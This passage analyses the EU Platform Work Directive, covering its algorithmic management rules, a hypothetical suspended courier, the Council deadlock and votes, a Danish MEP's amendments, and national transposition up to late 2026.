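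Representatives of self-employed people can receive the impact assessment and request reviews, but only on data protection and only where national law provides for such representatives. The first published version of the directive left the definition of these representatives unfinished. The EU added the missing words in a correction of February 2025, and the consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) includes them.

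The exception for business users could exclude many couriers from Article 11. A 2019 EU regulation defines business users broadly as people or companies that use an online platform to offer goods or services to consumers in the course of their trade. The argument for the exception is that this regulation has its own complaints procedure and safeguards for suspended accounts. But the Commission acknowledged in its proposal that the regulation did not cover important aspects of algorithmic management, such as the transparency of automated monitoring.

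Data protection is also a limited way to regulate work, because it governs what a platform does with information about people but does not set a minimum fee or limit working hours. A platform could fully disclose its pricing system, use only permitted data and still pay very little. Self-employed couriers may be able to bargain for better terms. Recital 29 refers to Commission guidelines under which their collective agreements with platforms fall outside the EU's ban on cartels.

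### What the directive adds to the GDPR

When the EU adopted the directive, Article 22 of the GDPR already gave people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that significantly affect them. The right has exceptions, including when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

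The directive goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its rights to an explanation and a review also cover decisions that software merely supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee confirm the result. Article 10(5) of the directive has no exceptions, so a platform cannot use the GDPR's contract exception to let software suspend an account. Under recital 39, platforms should not rely on consent to process personal data, because people who depend on a platform for income can rarely refuse freely. The directive also sets deadlines for the review and gives representatives a role in it, which Article 22 does not.

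Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where they concern data protection. They can fine companies up to the GDPR's higher ceiling, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### A suspended courier

Suppose that national law applies the directive as written, and that a courier fails a selfie check and the software raises a fraud alert because someone else may be using the account. Platforms have a reason to check, because some people rent accounts to undocumented migrants or minors (recital 59).

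By their first working day, the courier should have received a document explaining that the platform checks identities automatically and that suspected account rental can lead to suspension. The document should also list the data and main parameters the system uses. The platform does not have to publish its code or the exact score that triggers an alert.

On day 0, the day of the alert, an employee must decide whether to suspend the account. The software may recommend a suspension but may not lock the account itself. The directive has no exception for fraud or for a short precautionary lock, and recital 46 treats any limit on a person's ability to work through an account as a restriction. If the suspension takes effect immediately, the platform must give written reasons the same day. The courier can ask to discuss the case with the contact person.

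The courier requests a review on day 3, so the platform must reply in writing by day 17. But if the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and by day 14 at the latest, because that two-week limit is counted from the original decision. A platform that takes the full two weeks to reply could therefore miss the deadline for correcting its mistake. Member states could prevent this by setting a shorter limit for replies, since the directive allows rules more favourable to workers.

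The platform must correct a mistaken decision only if it infringed the courier's rights. Here the courier could probably rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Restoring the account would let the courier work again but would not replace two weeks' income. Article 11 provides for compensation when correction is impossible, and Article 18 gives a more general right to redress, so the courier would have a good argument for recovering the lost earnings. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, for instance by changing the selfie check.

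If the courier is self-employed and counts as a business user, the platform must still disclose the system and have a person decide on the suspension. But the courier would have to contest it under the 2019 regulation, without the deadlines in Article 11.

### Institutions and individual members

Comparing the texts can often show which institution changed a rule. The 250-worker threshold and the requirement that a human decide on suspensions came from Parliament, and the two-week limit for correcting decisions came from the Council. The weaker rule for workers without representatives is in none of the three earlier texts, so it must date from the negotiations between the institutions.

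The European Parliament published the human decision rule as amendment 122 in the committee's name, so the comparison cannot show which member was responsible for it. Vind's amendment 864, on consulting workers about all working conditions, has no equivalent among the committee's published amendments. The closest passage limits consultation to the introduction of automated systems and substantial changes to them.

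Three of Vind's amendments on employment status have close counterparts in EMPL's report. The committee's amendment 82, on platforms that exercise "the prerogatives of employers", resembles her amendment 557. Its amendment 91 uses the phrase "proactively apply" from her amendment 697, and its amendment 112 provides for a regular review with unions and employers like the one in her amendment 765. The committee therefore adopted ideas that Vind had put forward, but other members may have tabled the same wording. Amendment 112, like amendment 765, is the third in a series of new paragraphs, so the series was probably a joint effort.

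## The trilogues, the Council deadlock and the final votes

Member states blocked the Platform Work Directive twice, in December 2023 and February 2024, before accepting it. They disagreed mainly about when a courier should count as an employee. The rules on algorithmic management caused far less dispute, but they were part of the same bill and would have failed with it. Vind voted for the directive in April 2024. No known speech or statement of hers from the negotiations deals with its rules on algorithmic management.

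### Opening positions

EMPL approved Gualmini's report on 12 December 2022, and Parliament's president announced the mandate to negotiate on 16 January 2023. The European Parliament's *Digital workers* reports that one tenth of the members objected within 24 hours, which forced a vote of the full Parliament. On 2 February the plenary confirmed the mandate by 376 votes to 212, with 15 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers, European Parliament ready to negotiate with EU Council* reported that Gualmini called the vote "historic".

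Members of the centre-right EPP voted 90 to 49 against the mandate, according to HowTheyVote.eu, an independent site that compiles Parliament's roll calls. Renew split almost evenly. S&D voted 125 to 5 in favour, with one abstention and 13 members not voting. Vind had supported the mandate in committee, so she was probably among the 125.

Employment ministers settled the Council's position on 12 June 2023. The Commission had proposed that workers be presumed employees if a platform showed any two of five signs of controlling their work, such as setting pay or supervising performance electronically. The Council wanted to require three of seven signs. Parliament wanted the presumption to apply without a threshold of this kind.

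Under the Council's version, a courier in Copenhagen who wanted an employment contract would have had to show that the app met three of the seven criteria before the platform had to prove that the courier was self-employed. Parliament's version would have required the platform to prove this from the start.

Unions wanted a presumption that was easy to trigger. In *Fair arbejdsvilkår for platformsarbejde*, the Danish union 3F supported the Commission's proposal as a step in the right direction and complained that platforms were creative in finding ways to avoid employing people. The workers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, wanted companies in new sectors to compete without depending on exploitation and hoped for brief trilogues, according to the EESC's *The European Parliament adopts the Platform Work directive Report*.

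### The first deal

Negotiators reached a deal on 13 December 2023. It restored the Commission's threshold of two signs out of five, with some changes to the list. When the member states' ambassadors discussed the deal nine days later, Spain, which was chairing the Council, could not find a majority for it.

France was among the governments that refused. It argued that the text would turn many people into employees, including some who preferred to be self-employed. It also had its own system to protect, in which self-employed drivers and couriers elect representatives who bargain with the platforms. The platform companies similarly argued that many people chose this work because they could decide when to log in, and that a broad presumption would threaten that freedom and bring costly disputes over status.

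These objections have some force, since the Commission itself thought most people on platforms were really self-employed. But the presumption was rebuttable, so a platform could still have shown that a particular courier worked independently. Leaving the matter to individual lawsuits also costs governments money. The Commission estimated that misclassification deprived public budgets of up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social contributions, a figure that Simet and Bacciarelli cite.

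### The second deal and the blocking minority

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024, and negotiators reached a second deal on 8 February. They dropped the EU list of signs of employment and left each country to write its own test. The presumption of employment would apply when facts showed "control and direction" under national law and collective agreements, taking account of the EU court's case law.

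Gualmini described the result as "a balanced text that protects workers, good employers" and fair competition across Europe, according to the European Parliament's *Provisional deal on first EU-wide rules for platform workers*. Dragoș Pîslaru, who chaired EMPL, called it "the last opportunity" to pass the law. Parliament was due to stop work before the June elections, and the next one might have had different priorities.

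On 16 February the deal failed as well. Germany, France, Greece and Estonia withheld their support, and under the EU treaties those four countries were just enough to block it.

To pass a law like this one, the Council needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention does not count towards either figure, so it works like a vote against. Under the treaties, governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law only if there are at least four of them.

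Germany had roughly 18.8% of the EU's population, France 15.2%, Greece 2.3% and Estonia 0.3%. The table shows what would have happened if Greece, Estonia or both had changed sides.

| Governments withholding support | Number of states | Share of EU population | Could they block the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Greece, Estonia | 4 | 36.6% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Greece | 3 | 36.3% | No, too few states |
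| Germany, France, Estonia | 3 | 34.3% | No, too few states and too few people |
| Germany, France | 2 | 34.0% | No, too few states and too few people |

Germany and France, with a third of the EU's people between them, needed two other states to block the directive, so either small state could have ended the deadlock alone. Estonia added almost nothing to the population total, but it brought the number of blocking states to the required four.

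At a meeting of employment ministers on 11 March 2024, Greece and Estonia changed their position and supported the agreement, as SOLIDAR's *The EU finally sees platform workers* describes. They did so without winning a new round of amendments. The compromise text that the ambassadors had sent ministers three days earlier was in substance still the February deal.

Germany abstained because its coalition could not agree, according to *Zero for 27* (2026) in Thoughts of European, a personal newsletter on EU affairs. Its parties also split in Parliament's roll call in April, where members from the FDP, the coalition's liberal partner, voted against the directive, as Table.Media's *Parliament votes in favor of platform work law* (2024) noted. The German Social Democrats who took part voted for it.

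### What the deadlock did to the algorithmic management rules

By December 2023 the negotiators had largely settled the chapter on algorithmic management, and the second deal kept most of it unchanged. The governments that refused to sign were not seeking weaker rules on suspensions or personal data. Still, a third failure to agree would have delayed those rules for years or stopped them altogether.

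The compromise on employment also affected how many people some of these rules would cover. Where the presumption is hard to trigger, more couriers will remain self-employed and fall outside the duties on health and safety and on consultation, which apply only to platform workers.

### Parliament and the Council adopt the directive

EMPL endorsed the agreement on 19 March 2024 (European Parliament, *EU Parliament's Employment and Social Affairs Committee endorses platform work directive*, 2024). The plenary approved it on 24 April by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's figures for the two plenary votes show a marked shift in opinion over fourteen months.

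| Group | Mandate, February 2023 (for / against / abstained) | Final text, April 2024 (for / against / abstained) |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 49 / 90 / 6 | 149 / 9 / 2 |
| S&D | 125 / 5 / 1 | 122 / 0 / 5 |
| Renew | 43 / 39 / 6 | 77 / 20 / 1 |
| Greens/EFA | 62 / 0 / 1 | 68 / 0 / 0 |
| ECR | 6 / 52 / 0 | 40 / 9 / 12 |
| ID | 42 / 11 / 1 | 34 / 14 / 2 |
| The Left | 31 / 0 / 0 | 32 / 0 / 0 |
| Members outside the groups | 18 / 15 / 0 | 32 / 4 / 2 |

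Most of the new support came from the EPP, ECR and Renew. Both texts required a human decision on suspensions, but only the first included the strong EU-wide presumption of employment. This is consistent with employment status having been the main obstacle, but members may also have been more willing to accept a finished compromise than Parliament's opening position.

The Council could not adopt the text immediately because Parliament had voted before the lawyers and translators finished their work and had to approve a corrected version. Parliament did so on 17 September 2024, and the Council adopted the directive on 14 October. According to Thoughts of a European, no government voted against it and only Germany abstained, which means that France had changed its position and voted in favour.

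Denmark voted in favour, and it had not been among the four governments that blocked the February deal. These votes show that the Danish government accepted the compromise, but not what it had asked for during the drafting.

### How Vind and other Danish members voted

Vind and the other two Danish Social Democrats, Niels Fuglsang and Christel Schaldemose, were among the 554 members who voted for the directive, according to the roll-call record of the European Parliament (2024). Eleven of Denmark's fourteen members voted for it and three voted against. The eleven ranged from Nikolaj Villumsen of The Left to Anders Vistisen of the nationalist Danish People's Party, so a Danish member's vote in favour is little evidence of special involvement.

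The three who voted against were Pernille Weiss of the EPP and two members of the liberal party Venstre, Asger Christensen and Erik Poulsen. A third Venstre member, Morten Løkkegaard, voted for the directive and then recorded that he had meant to vote against it. Venstre was then governing Denmark with Vind's party, so its MEPs opposed a law that their government supported in the Council.

All five S&D members who abstained were Swedish Social Democrats. Unions and Social Democrats in both Sweden and Denmark have often been wary of EU employment law because they prefer to regulate work through collective agreements. Vind came from that tradition and could have abstained on the same grounds. Her vote in favour suggests that she thought the directive was compatible with the Danish system, or worth having anyway. The roll call does not record members' reasons, and it covers the whole agreement,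 not just the algorithmic management rules.

### What Vind said in public

Vind's clearest public statement on platform work remains her September 2021 speech on the resolution that preceded the directive. The speech was about employment status. In July 2021 she also spoke in EMPL, in a debate with the jobs commissioner on the EU's health and safety strategy, at the meeting where the committee voted on that resolution. The minutes list her among the speakers but do not record what she said (European Parliament, 2021). The debate's subject is close to that of amendment 864, her proposal a year later on consulting workers.

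No known plenary speech or written explanation of vote by Vind from the period of the negotiations deals with algorithmic management. Neither does any known Danish press coverage or statement from unions, her party or S&D from that period. Her nine amendments on Parltrack are her only known text on the directive.

That gap should not count much against her. MEPs give many interviews to local papers and union magazines that are hard to find later, and the Danish union press would have had good reason to call a former vice-chair of HK Privat. But interviews that can't be found are not evidence of what she achieved, and any that turned up would mainly show what she wanted.

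### After the deadline of 2 December 2026

Two months before the deadline, no country had the directive fully in force, according to Thoughts of a European. Four countries then met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans, as Haász reports from EUobserver's survey. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

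Denmark was further behind, as one of eight countries that had not published a draft law by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, who write for Human Rights Watch. The Danish employment ministry has, however, commissioned reports on possible designs for a presumption of employment and on the typical risks of algorithmic management.

Germany had no draft either. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, asked for a bill on 25 September 2026, on the initiative of three states. The labour ministry was considering banning platforms from using subcontractors but did not plan to extend the directive's rules beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

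A delay in passing the national law matters because people generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. The courier in Copenhagen cannot yet demand that Wolt follow Article 10(5), which requires a person to decide on a suspension. The courier can still use the GDPR, and violating it can be expensive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not transposed the directive, so the fine must have rested on older law.

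They also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that the company later cleared nearly half of that group of wrongdoing. Texas has different laws and the results are self-reported, but the survey gives an idea of what a human decision before suspension might prevent.

The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late to write a directive on whistleblowers into national law. Such cases take years, so the threat of a fine may do little for couriers in the meantime.

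Besides the problem of timing, Stawiska reports that unions warn some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. The European Trade Union Confederation published Wray's (2026) *The Platform Work Directive*, an article-by-article guide with a chapter on algorithmic management, to help unions influence the national drafts. National governments now have to settle several points the directive left open, including the test for employment and the rights of self-employed people's representatives.

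In December 2025 Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. The Commission can decline but must give reasons. The same month, it began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the subjects, and planned to publish a proposal by the end of 2026. Neither step creates any rights. If software sets a warehouse worker's pace and flags slow shifts, the directive still protects that worker only if the work is organised through a platform.
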